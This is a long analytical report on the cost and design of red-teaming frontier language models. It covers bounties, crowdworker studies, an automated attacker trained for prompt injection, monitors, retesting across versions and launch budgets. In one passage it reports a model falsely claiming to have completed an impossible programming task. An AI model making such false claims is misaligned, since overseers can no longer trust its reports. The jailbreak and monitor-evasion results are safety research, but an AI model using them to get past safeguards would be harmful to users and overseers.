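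Secrecy makes this gamble less attractive. Entrants to OpenAI's current programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so a tester who fails to win may have no pay and no result to publish. Anthropic, by contrast, named the winners of its public demonstration. But openness limits the questions a developer can ask. For its first bounty, Anthropic chose questions that would not reveal hazardous information, although Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that match what a malicious user would need to know.

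Prize totals also exclude the work of running the contest. HackerOne's staff used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to mark the entries in the first bounty, and testers could revise a report once after feedback. A quarter of the 113 reports didn't qualify for the final analysis, mostly because they were invalid or on the wrong subject, but someone still had to sort them. It took an investigation to establish that one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a fault in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model, though finding the fault was useful.

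Automatic marking saves labour but needs checking. In the public demonstration, the marker refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Anthropic corrected the errors and re-marked the entries of two people who had fallen one question short of a full pass. OpenAI saved time on the Gray Swan contest by reviewing only 60 of the 277 reports. If each report took two hours to review, this would have reduced the work from 554 hours to 120. At $100 an hour, the review would have cost $12,000, about half of a typical top prize.

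## What research exercises show about extra testers and automation

Anthropic's early crowdworker project helps show what another tester adds, because Anthropic logged how many attacks each person made. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks (one conversation each) on early chatbots. Anthropic paid most of them $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and they could finish at least two sets an hour. The whole collection therefore took an estimated maximum of 3,900 hours and cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000, or less than $2 per attack.

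About 50 of the crowdworkers made 80% of the attacks, or around 620 each. The other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were clearly better than average at getting harmful answers, and others were clearly worse. An extra worker chosen at random would probably have added little, but a busy and skilled one could have added a lot.

A large number of attacks did not guarantee useful ones. Most workers were paid per set, which gave them a reason to work fast, and some reused one sentence with a few words changed. The collection also had gaps. None of the attacks asked for harmful computer code, although the models had been trained on code, and Anthropic's staff informally found a whole class of successful attacks that the collection lacked.

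Reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Ganguli and colleagues had three people re-rate each of 1,000 conversations and compared their ratings with the attacker's own. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement among the four raters was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure, and to 0.55 when the attacker's rating was left out. The attackers considered about 35% of their attacks successful, or $4 to $5 per success, but the cost could have been quite different with other judges.

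### Diminishing returns

If each tester independently has the same probability *p* of finding a particular flaw, the chance that all *n* testers miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table uses *p* = 0.05 and an invented price of $2,000 per tester (20 hours at $100 an hour).

| Testers | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Gain over the previous row | Cost per percentage point gained |
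|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 40% | 40 points | $500 |
| 25 | About 72% | 32 points | $930 |
| 100 | About 99% | 27 points | $5,500 |

For a flaw that one tester in 20 would find, the last 75 testers cost $150,000 and add less to the chance of finding it than the first ten, who cost $20,000. This doesn't hold for a flaw that one in 200 would find. A hundred testers have a 39% chance of finding that one, about the same as ten testers have with the easier flaw. A campaign can therefore reach the point where new reports mostly repeat old ones and still be likely to miss a flaw that few testers would find. If nobody in the group has the knowledge to look for a flaw, *p* is zero and extra testers of the same kind don't help.

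The formula overstates the chance of success when testers work in similar ways. If the hundred testers were ten groups of ten, and everyone in a group had learned the same methods and tried the same things, their chance would be 40% instead of 99%. Ten independent testers would have the same chance at a tenth of the price.

When testers share a chat channel, one who posts a partial success may help a colleague finish it, which makes the group more likely to find that flaw. Sharing also draws testers away from flaws that nobody has noticed yet. The 19 biologists who tested GPT-5 shared a channel, so their work doesn't count as 19 separate searches.

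OpenAI designed one exercise to discourage sharing. In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), 127 remote workers tried to make a small model, GPT-5 mini, break rules set by its operator, such as never revealing a PIN. They attacked the original model, a version retrained to resist such attacks, and the retrained version with a monitor checking its answers. Each combination of version and task type had its own pot, into which OpenAI put $30 per assigned worker, usually $510 for 17 people. Workers who succeeded split the pot, so giving away a working attack would have reduced their own share.

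| Version | Success rate per task | Average attempts per task | Attempts per success (arithmetic) | Chance that at least one of 17 succeeds (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 33 | 91 | Over 99% |
| Retrained | 12% | 52 | 448 | 88% |
| Retrained, with monitor | 7% | 43 | 607 | 71% |

The last column applies the formula above. The two defences together cut an individual's success rate by four-fifths, but a team of 17 would still usually have succeeded. The true team figures are probably somewhat lower, because some tasks were presumably harder than others and successes would cluster on the easier ones.

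Prize money per success also rose as the defences improved, from at most about $83 for the original model to at most about $420 for the version with the monitor. These figures are based on $30 per worker per task and exclude base pay.

### What better instructions add

A developer that wants more findings can also rewrite the testers' instructions. Feffer and colleagues tested 45 versions of the instructions with an attacking program, which succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harm and 14.4% when they didn't. Without examples, a developer would need about 50% more attempts to get as many successes. The success rate was 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without.

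The success rate also depended on how specifically the instructions named the harm, but the effect varied by type of harm. For physical harm, the rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it was 20.7% when the instructions named only a general area, 16.0% for a narrower area, and 22.7% for a particular act. Medium-length instructions did worse than both short and long ones.

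In Feffer and colleagues' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm named in the assignment changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model. If one campaign finds more than another, the difference may therefore be due nearly as much to the assignment as to the model.

The effect of examples is less certain than it appears. All 45 versions came from five sets of real instructions, and each set either had examples or didn't, so some other difference between the sets could explain the effect. The main results held when a leading commercial model wrote the attacks. Trying two sets of instructions on human testers for a few hours would cost far less than hiring 50% more testers.

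### People and programs compared

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site where the security company Dreadnode hosts puzzles such as making a chatbot reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automated sessions averaged about 473 attempts, and manual sessions averaged eight.

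Successful manual solutions were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. These medians don't match the paper's description of manual work as about five times faster. Timing started at a user's first submission, so it would have excluded any time spent writing a program beforehand.

Users chose their own methods, so the comparison is weak evidence that automation caused the higher success rate. Mulla and colleagues point out that people don't write a program for a puzzle they can solve in five minutes. People who can write one may also already be better attackers. The paper recommends combining human creativity with automation, but users who combined manual and automated attacks on a puzzle succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. Perhaps many of the users who combined methods turned to automation after failing by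 hand.

An appendix to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two more reasons for caution. Open contests attract many beginners, so the average entrant is a poor stand-in for a skilled red teamer. Programs also often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people, so measuring success per attempt can make an efficient program look bad. For budgeting, success per dollar or per day would be more useful.

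The strongest evidence that a program can replace skilled people comes from OpenAI. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. They tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had written attacks. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, did about as well as the human entrants when it wrote a single attack without first trying it on the target. It did better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still, substantially outperforming the human entrants.

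A stronger attacker seems to matter most on hard problems. In ten data-theft tests, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy ones, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. A developer that compared the two only on easy tests could wrongly conclude that the cheaper, untrained attacker was good enough.

GPT-Red's extra ability took a lot of computing to train, roughly as much as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, in which the model learns by being rewarded for good results. But OpenAI can reuse GPT-Red, including on later models. Human attacks from the 2025 competition no longer worked on GPT-5.6, and the one apparent success was a marking error. To learn more from human attacks, OpenAI would have to pay people for new ones, whereas GPT-Red can write new attacks for each version.

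The result doesn't show that GPT-Red could replace a whole campaign. People had written the competition's scenarios and set the attacker's goals, and it was fairly easy to tell whether an attack had worked. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss. They work for the company that built GPT-Red, and independent researchers might have chosen a harder comparison.

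People and programs tend to miss different attacks. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often fail to find effective attacks that look unnatural, while programs with access to a model's internal workings do find them. Some strategies that people invented don't arise in automated testing, yet work on many models. A program can try thousands of variations on a skilled person's new idea, so the idea can be worth much more than the one finding it produces.

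### How far the results apply to experts

Feffer and colleagues reviewed earlier work, found 38 red-teaming exercises with human testers, and sorted many of them by size, length and expertise. The table shows how many exercises they list in each group. Many exercises are missing from at least one of the three categories, and one appears under two kinds of expertise.

| Category | Group | Exercises listed |
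|---|---|---|
| People | Fewer than 100 | 15 |
| | 100 to 999 | 3 |
| | 1,000 or more | 1 |
| Duration | Less than an hour | 2 |
| | Hours to days | 4 |
| | Weeks | 3 |
| Expertise | Experienced red teamers | 4 |
| | Experts in a subject | 9 |
| | Crowdworkers | 2 |
| | General public | 1 |

More exercises used subject experts than crowdworkers, but much of that expertise had little to do with weapons or cyberattacks. The nine expert exercises include one on healthcare, one on copyright at a medical centre, and one on how models perform from Spanish and Basque perspectives. They also include Anthropic's first classifier bounty, which did cover weapons, though its entrants were mostly people with jailbreaking experience.

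The studies that most closely measured success used crowdworkers, volunteers or programs, mostly on tasks where anyone could see whether an attack had worked, such as extracting a PIN. By contrast, Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowdworkers knew enough to judge a chatbot's instructions for making a bomb or an illegal drug, a problem that more crowdworkers wouldn't have solved.

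The models are also older or weaker than those that developers now release. Anthropic's crowdworkers attacked systems from 2022 or earlier, Dreadnode's data end in March 2025, and GPT-5 mini was a small model even at release. If the safeguards on current models are harder to break, each tester's chance of success is lower than in these studies. A developer would then pay more for each finding, but could also add more testers before extra ones contributed almost nothing.

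Experts also cost far more per hour. In one exercise described by Feffer and colleagues, cybersecurity professionals received $2,000 for ten hours of attacking computer systems in competition with an AI agent. That is $200 an hour, twice what most of GPT-4's testers earned and more than ten times what Anthropic's crowdworkers could expect at two sets an hour. On tasks that both groups can do, professionals are the cheaper choice only if they find more than ten times as many flaws per hour. The crowdworkers' lower pay is no advantage when only a specialist would recognise the flaw.

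## How cost grows with risk domains and model versions

A developer that adds a risk domain has to find new experts, write new instructions and decide what a dangerous answer would look like. If it changes the model after testing, it may also have to pay some of the same experts again. A simple formula keeps the two costs apart:

> Total = sum over domains of [set-up + (testers × hours × hourly rate × overhead factor) × (sum over versions of the share repeated)]

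The table defines the terms and gives assumed values for an invented example with five domains.

| Term | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Spending on a domain before testing starts, such as analysing threats, writing scoring rules and recruiting testers | $50,000 per domain |
| Testers × hours | Tester-hours in one full campaign | 380 per domain |
| Hourly rate | A tester's pay for one hour | $150 |
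| Overhead factor | A multiplier for costs that rise with tester-hours, such as managing testers and reviewing their reports | 1.5 |
| Share repeated | The part of a full campaign that the developer runs on a given version | 1 for the first version |

The 380 hours match OpenAI's campaign on biological jailbreaks of GPT-5. The rate is halfway between the $100 that most GPT-4 testers earned and the $200 that cybersecurity professionals earned in another exercise. The set-up cost and the overhead factor are guesses.

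One full campaign in one domain costs 380 × $150 × 1.5, or $85,500. Set-up adds $50,000, bringing the cost to $135,500 per domain, or $677,500 for five domains. If the developer tests four versions and repeats the full campaign for each, with set-up done only once per domain, the total is $1.96 million. If it repeats only a quarter of the campaign for versions two to four, it runs the equivalent of 1.75 full campaigns per domain, and the total is about $1.0 million.

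| Hourly rate (assumed) | One version | Four versions, a quarter repeated | Four versions, all repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $535,000 | $749,000 | $1.39 million |
| $150 | $677,500 | $998,000 | $1.96 million |
| $200 | $820,000 | $1.25 million | $2.53 million |
| $300 | $1.11 million | $1.75 million | $3.67 million |

Tripling the hourly rate from $100 to $300 only doubles the cost of testing one version, because the set-up cost stays the same. The amount of retesting can affect the total cost more than the rate does. A developer that pays $300 an hour and repeats a quarter of the work spends less than one that pays $150 an hour and repeats all of it.

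The three cases involve 1,900, 3,325 and 7,600 tester-hours, whatever the rate of pay. OpenAI's lower total for GPT-5, more than 5,000 hours, is between the last two, so the amount of labour in the example is realistic even if the prices are wrong.

### What another domain adds

Staff can reuse most of their analysis of biological weapons threats, and of who might carry them out, for the next model. For GPT-5, OpenAI relied on the threat analysis and the classification of dangerous biological content that it had described for ChatGPT agent three weeks earlier. It also seems to have used the same ten scoring rubrics for its contracted biologists and for the Gray Swan contest.

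This is why the formula counts set-up once per domain. However, a more capable model can make part of the old analysis obsolete. For GPT-5.5's cyber testing, OpenAI largely kept the threat analysis from an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, but gave particular attention to the newer dangers of models searching for software flaws on a large scale and chaining several flaws into one attack. If each later version in the example required repeating a tenth of the set-up, the total would rise by $75,000.

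Labour costs grow with the number of domains because experts in one field can rarely judge answers in another. OpenAI's attack-planning testers for GPT-5 came from defence, intelligence and law enforcement, and few of them could have judged whether a laboratory protocol would work. A single domain can also need more than one kind of specialist. For example, computational biologists made up half of OpenAI's team for biological jailbreaks.

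Skill at jailbreaking transfers between domains more easily than subject expertise. A tester who knows little biology can attack a model's biological safeguards if a biologist has written the questions and the scoring rubric. OpenAI supplied the prompts and rubrics for some of the biological testing of GPT-5.5. A developer can save money by using the same attackers in several domains and paying subject experts only to write rubrics and judge difficult answers. This works less well if the attack itself requires specialist knowledge, such as knowing which harmless-looking question would fill a gap in a plan.

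The number of domains also depends on what a developer leaves to automated tests. Ahmad and colleagues give an illustrative list of at least a dozen areas, including privacy, law, medicine and elections. On the assumptions above, twelve full expert campaigns would cost about $1.6 million for one model version. But Ahmad and colleagues say the choice between human testing and an established benchmark should depend on how mature and trustworthy the benchmark is, so some areas may need few or no expert hours.

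### Languages, voices, images and tools

Within a domain, each new language or type of input multiplies the combinations testers could try. Suppose a developer tests one domain in three languages, by text and by voice. Full campaigns for all six combinations would take 2,280 tester-hours in total and cost $513,000 before set-up. Running one full campaign and spending a tenth as long on each of the other five combinations would take 570 hours and cost about $128,000. The cheaper plan makes sense only if most weaknesses appear in every combination.

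Covering more languages and voices also adds to the set-up work, because the developer has to recruit suitable speakers. Their work may remain useful afterwards, though. OpenAI used the variety of voices and accents in its GPT-4o red-teaming data to build tests of how well the model served different speakers.

Each attempt takes longer when the model can use tools. In GPT-5's biological campaigns, the model could browse the web and run code, so a tester may have had to check search results and program output as well as the answer. Outside testers attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards while the model carried out multi-step tasks. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers' records to become more complicated as models take more kinds of input and use other systems.

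The way a developer sells its model can also add a campaign. GPT-5 was the first model that OpenAI both offered through its API and treated as "High" in biology, its category for models that might help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the API, OpenAI may not be able to tell whether a dangerous request comes from the company that bought access or from one of that company's users. Tests inside ChatGPT would not have examined that problem, and OpenAI ran separate campaigns for ChatGPT and the API.

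### What developers repeat for a new version

OpenAI monitors GPT-5's conversations for biological danger with models taken from ChatGPT agent, and it reprinted their earlier test results instead of running new tests. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the main monitor had caught about 84% of the content it should have flagged.

Reprinting the old scores was reasonable in one respect, because the test used saved prompts and answers, and an unchanged monitor would have scored much the same again. A test on new answers from GPT-5 would have been more useful, since its safe, partial answers could be harder to classify than a plain refusal, but biologists would have had to label them. OpenAI did have people attack the whole system, including the monitors. This is how AISI found a jailbreak that passed every layer, which the reprinted scores could not have revealed.

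OpenAI also reuses results within a family of models. It treated the safety results for GPT-5's main reasoning model as strong proxies for the "pro" setting, which runs the same model with extra compute, and did not rerun the evaluations. It generally did the same for GPT-5.5 Pro, but ran separate tests where it thought the extra compute might change the risk. GPT-5's smaller versions went through the standard automated safety tests.

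Other testers have worked on more than one version of a model. Microsoft's AI Red Team attacked several checkpoints of GPT-5, and a minority of the testing in OpenAI's biological comparison used earlier checkpoints. SecureBio assessed the biological abilities of two GPT-5.5 checkpoints from April 2 to 9, 2026, two weeks before release. Both differed slightly from the released model, so SecureBio planned to rerun its evaluations on the released version. OpenAI doesn't report what share of this testing repeated earlier tests, so the example's figure of one quarter can't be checked against real campaigns.

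The clearest case of partial retesting is the external cyber red-teaming of GPT-5.5. OpenAI says these campaigns confirmed that later safeguard configurations held up better against jailbreak strategies testers had already used. Such a retest is cheap because nobody has to invent an attack. It shows whether a repair worked, but not whether it created a new weakness.

### Rules for retesting

OpenAI set one explicit trigger in advance for further investigation of GPT-5.5, a 30% jump over GPT-5.4 on a group of biochemistry tests. The score rose only from 30.97% to 32.32%. A trigger like this can save a lot of expert time, but it tests the model's knowledge and would not detect a weaker safeguard.

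The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models also combines cheap checks with occasional full assessments. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code commit to "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. A company might define these points by elapsed time, amount of training or a change in who can use the model. They also commit to a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, but need not repeat earlier parts that are "still appropriate".

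This allows the repeated share in the formula to be below 1 but doesn't specify its value. A company that finds the risks unacceptable commits to adding safeguards and then assessing the risks again from the beginning, which could mean paying to test another version.

The code may also let a company skip outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator, according to an online encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Comparable benchmark performance is part of the test for similarity. This seems a weak basis for skipping a search for jailbreaks, because AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on a science test and their resistance to attack.

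### Turning findings into automated tests

Because this form of red teaming is expensive, Ahmad and colleagues recommend turning its findings into tests that a developer can repeat quickly and cheaply. Human testers of DALL-E 3 first found gaps in its defences against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI gave some of their prompts to GPT-4, which wrote many more like them. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passed requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or sufficiently rewritten the forbidden ones.

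Developers can reuse expert-written attacks to compare later models without commissioning new ones. For GPT-5, OpenAI reused difficult prompts that testers with biosafety-related doctorates had written in an earlier campaign. The older o3 gave a safe response to 82.9% of them, GPT-5's main reasoning model to 92.1%, and the smaller version of that model to 93.6%.

These tests lose value as models improve. GPT-5's main reasoning model scored at least 99.5% in every category of a test that added known jailbreaks to harmful requests, which left almost no room to measure progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) replaces that test with a harder one, based on red-teaming exercises, in which attackers adapt over a long conversation. Automation doesn't end the need for human testers, because someone has to keep finding attacks that work on current models.

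A developer can also weaken a test by training on similar material. GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of attacks in one prompt-injection test and 97.8% in another. But OpenAI took both tests from the same data it used for training, and warns that they don't show how the model would handle new attacks.

Even a good automated test needs people to maintain it and interpret the results. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 scored 83.7% for avoiding help with non-violent crime. Seven weeks later, it reported 99.0% for the same model and category. OpenAI cautions that it uses the latest versions of older models and that the tests vary somewhat. GPT-5.5 also scored lower than GPT-5.4 on hate speech. An investigation found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

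Automation therefore pays off only if a developer uses the tests often enough. Suppose a developer spends $30,000 per domain turning findings into tests, and can then repeat 10% of the human campaign for each later version instead of 25%. It would save about $12,800 per domain on each version and recover the $30,000 with the third later version.

### A failed retest of GPT-5.5

After AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI changed them several times. The version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. The launch configuration blocked the serious jailbreaks from OpenAI's other outside cyber campaigns, but OpenAI does not say whether it also blocked AISI's.

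AISI lacked a correctly configured version of the model, and perhaps the time to test it. Tester pay was probably not the obstacle, since another 40 hours of expert work would cost $9,000 at the example's rate and overhead, and AISI doesn't need OpenAI to pay its staff. OpenAI does not explain why it released the model before AISI had finished the check.

The incident also shows a weakness in the formula, which leaves out the work engineers do to prepare each version and confirm that it matches what customers will get. If they make a mistake, the developer can pay for the testing and still not learn whether the product is safe. Before each round, staff could check that the test version blocks a few known attacks in the same way as the launch version. This short check would probably cost less than one wasted day of testing.

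### How long testers get

Time can limit a test even when the developer has plenty of money. METR had three weeks to assess whether GPT-5 could act dangerously on its own. It said that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to respond would already have passed, because OpenAI could have been using the model internally, or the model could have been stolen, before METR got access. More hours of testing at that stage would not have solved this problem. Information from OpenAI about the model's training made METR more confident in its assessment, which suggests that developers can make short tests more useful by sharing more.

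The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had sharply reduced its testing time. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week under the new schedule and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

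OpenAI had promised to create specially trained versions of its models to look for dangerous abilities but, according to the report, had done this only with older, less capable ones. In the same report, a former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it then developed further.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said it followed best practice on specially trained versions, for which there was no standard requirement.

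Testing labour fell by less than the drop from six months to a few days suggests. GPT-4's testers typically worked only 10 to 40 hours each over several months, and someone who is free all week can do 40 hours in five days. But a short testing period excludes experts who can't leave their main jobs at short notice. It also leaves little time to fix the model, and adding testers can't solve that.

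A developer that ran four rounds of testing, each as long as OpenAI's ten-day biological jailbreak campaign, with five days for repairs between rounds, would need 55 days even if it tested every domain at once. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only 49 days apart, on March 5 and April 23, 2026. It could have started testing GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.4, but the same staff would then have had to manage both sets of tests.

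GPT-5.5 was at least the fifth numbered successor to GPT-5 in less than nine months. At $150 an hour, fully testing five successors across five domains would cost about $2.1 million, while repeating only a quarter of the tests for each would cost about $530,000. A developer may be able to afford the full testing, but would find it much harder to fit five complete rounds of testing and repair into the release schedule.

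A developer can avoid some of this pressure by having its safeguards tested continuously, as OpenAI did with AISI in 2025. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that long-term testing can go deeper than a single test before release. AISI found problems while OpenAI was still building the safeguards, so each launch didn't have to wait for a new round of testing. The testing must still include the finished product, because some of the weaknesses AISI found were in how OpenAI had configured it.

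The European code requires signatories to confirm their written safety plans at least two weeks before they put a model on the market. This deadline doesn't guarantee outside testers two weeks with the finished model.

### When earlier results are good enough

The case for relying on earlier results is strongest when a developer has changed little. If a new version uses the same monitor and gives similar answers, a full campaign would mostly confirm what the developer already knows, and the money could instead pay for deeper tests of whatever is new. In the example, a developer that fully retests one changed domain and repeats a tenth of the work in the other four spends about $120,000 per version. Repeating a quarter of the work in all five domains costs slightly less, $107,000, but the changed domain then gets only a quarter of the full testing.

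It is difficult to know what has changed between model versions. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of trials, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 showed no deceptive actions on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour. A developer that assumed the new model would behave like the old one would have been right about most of these tests, but would have missed the large increase in false claims.

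Model size is not a reliable guide either. In simulated cyberattacks, the smaller version of GPT-5's reasoning model solved one scenario without help that the larger one solved only with hints. On a test of practical biological knowledge, GPT-5.5 Pro scored slightly above the experts' score of 80%, while GPT-5.5 scored below it. These tests measured ability rather than safeguards, but they show that developers can go wrong when they infer one model's results from those of another in the same family.

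An earlier negative result may also have been luck. ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at one simulated cyberattack when OpenAI first tested it. OpenAI later ran 30 attempts, and the agent succeeded once. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row. A developer that applies such a result to a new model may be relying on a finding that was unreliable even for the old one.

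The best compromise is probably to run automated tests on every version and add human testers wherever the results change or the developer has altered a safeguard. A small amount of randomly assigned human testing in the other domains would guard against changes that the automated tests don't measure. In the example, a quarter-campaign in one domain costs about $21,000. With a 5% chance of finding a serious new flaw before release, it would be worth the money if finding that flaw early saved the developer more than about $430,000.

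## Red-teaming labour compared with other launch costs

The outside labour for GPT-5 probably cost between $0.5 million and $1.5 million. This estimate multiplies OpenAI's lower total of 5,000 tester-hours by an assumed $100 to $300 an hour. Most GPT-4 testers earned the lower rate, and the higher one is a guess at what a specialist firm might charge. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. The testers' labour would have cost 0.01% to 0.03% of that amount.

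Errors in the labour estimate hardly affect the comparison. The higher total of 9,000 hours would cost $2.7 million at $300 an hour. Adding 50% for management and review brings it to about $4 million, still less than 0.1% of $5 billion. To reach 1%, testers would have to charge $10,000 an hour for 5,000 hours, or work 167,000 hours at $300.

### What the labour estimate leaves out

The estimate is of the value of the testers' work, rather than what OpenAI paid for it. Microsoft presumably paid its own 70 experts, and taxpayers paid the staff of the American and British institutes, whose hours OpenAI seems to have included in its total. If other organisations paid for half of the 5,000 hours, OpenAI's share would be $250,000 to $750,000. The total may also leave out assessments by METR, which takes no fees, and Apollo Research, which normally charges for its work.

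OpenAI's own staff probably cost more than the testers. Sevilla and colleagues put the average base salary at OpenAI at $310,000 in 2025 and add 40% for benefits, for a total of $434,000 a year. If ten employees spent four months planning the GPT-5 campaigns, recruiting testers and judging their reports, their salaries and benefits would come to about $1.4 million, near the top of the range for all the outside labour.

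Including shares raises the cost of staff much further. In 2025, OpenAI awarded its staff $6 billion in shares, or roughly $2 million for each of its about 3,000 mid-year employees. At that average, the same ten people would have cost about $8 million, and an hour of an employee's time would cost over $1,300, several times as much as an outside expert's. A few very highly paid researchers probably pull the average up, so a campaign manager likely costs less.

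The estimate also omits the cost of the testing platform, the compute for running the tested models, and repairs to the safeguards. The cost of repairs is difficult to attribute to red-teaming because engineers would have been improving the safeguards before launch anyway.

### Research and training

The $5 billion covers everything OpenAI spent on research and development from the release of o3 in April 2025 until August. Sevilla and colleagues start there because they assume work on GPT-5 began after o3's release. The total includes work on other products and failed experiments, but excludes earlier research that GPT-5 drew on. They say there is no clean way to separate one model's share. They work for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing and finances of AI and has commercial relationships with several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

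Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, later reported from leaked audited documents that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues had estimated $15 billion. If the estimate for the four months before GPT-5 was too low by the same proportion, the true figure was about $6.4 billion, and the testers' labour was an even smaller share. Both sources give revenue of about $13.1 billion. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, repeats the revenue figure and credits the leak to Zitron and the Financial Times.

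The labour looks much less trivial when compared with the cost of GPT-5's final training run, which produced the released model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which it estimates cost slightly less than $500 million. As an illustration, it suggests that newer methods could match GPT-4.5 for about $22 million. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5, so its final run presumably cost more than $22 million. A reasonable guess is therefore $20 million to $500 million, which would make the testers' labour 0.1% to 7.5% of the run's cost.

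Even the estimate for GPT-4.5 is rough. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures together give about $130 million and the high ones about $1.2 billion, though neither extreme is likely.

Final runs are also a small part of what developers spend on computing for research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts them at 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on this computing in 2024. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

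Total research spending is the better comparison for judging whether OpenAI could afford more testers. The cost of the final training run is more useful to a developer that has already done most of its research and wants to know how much testing adds to the cost of one more model.

| Comparator | Amount (estimates unless marked) | Scope | Testers' labour per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's final training run, 2025 | $20–500 million | One model | $1–$75 |
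| Research and development, April to August 2025 | About $5 billion | Whole company, four months | $0.10–$0.30 |
| Computing for research and development, 2025 | About $9 billion (projection) | Whole company, one year | $0.06–$0.17 |
| Staff who ran the products, August to December 2025 | About $1 billion | All products, four months | $0.50–$1.50 |
| Sales and marketing, August to December 2025 | About $0.5 billion | All products, four months | $1–$3 |
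| All costs and expenses, 2025 | $34 billion (leaked accounts) | Whole company, one year | $0.01–$0.04 |

The two yearly rows make the contrast look larger than it is, because they compare the testing of one release with everything OpenAI did in a year, including other releases that had their own testers.

The gap has probably grown since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. All the outside labour for GPT-5 cost as much as 7 to 20 minutes of that spending, although Anthropic's figure covers every product it runs and every model it was training.

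### Staff, marketing, data and evaluations

The $1 billion for staff, most of it paid in shares, covers only the employees who kept the products running in the four months after the launch. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that 40% of staff costs went on this work, the same percentage as for computing.

Of the launch costs in the table, marketing is the least certain. Sevilla and colleagues estimated it by scaling up a reported figure of $300 million for OpenAI's sales and marketing in 2024. The leaked accounts show $1.11 billion for that year and $5.73 billion for 2025. Sevilla and colleagues had seen a similar discrepancy in earlier reports, and suggested that the larger figures include computing for free ChatGPT users. That may be only part of the explanation, because just $527 million of the $17.2 billion that Microsoft charged OpenAI in 2025 was for sales and marketing. To account for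 the whole difference, most of the computing for free users would have had to come from other suppliers. If the true marketing cost was three times the estimate, the testers' labour cost about $0.30 to $1 for every $1,000 spent on marketing.

Developers also pay people to write and rate training data. OpenAI's accounts, as Zitron reports them, do not separate this from other research spending. If it made up 1% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025, a share invented for illustration, it would have cost $192 million. That is at least 128 times the cost of outside red-teaming labour for GPT-5, though it would cover a year of work on every model.

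Evaluations need human labour that OpenAI doesn't count as red teaming. OpenAI designed its long questions on biological threats with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous biological agents, and had a biosecurity expert check the automatic marking. For a test of software engineering, professional engineers wrote the checks by hand, and each set went through three independent reviews. OpenAI can reuse both tests, so only part of their cost should count towards GPT-5's launch.

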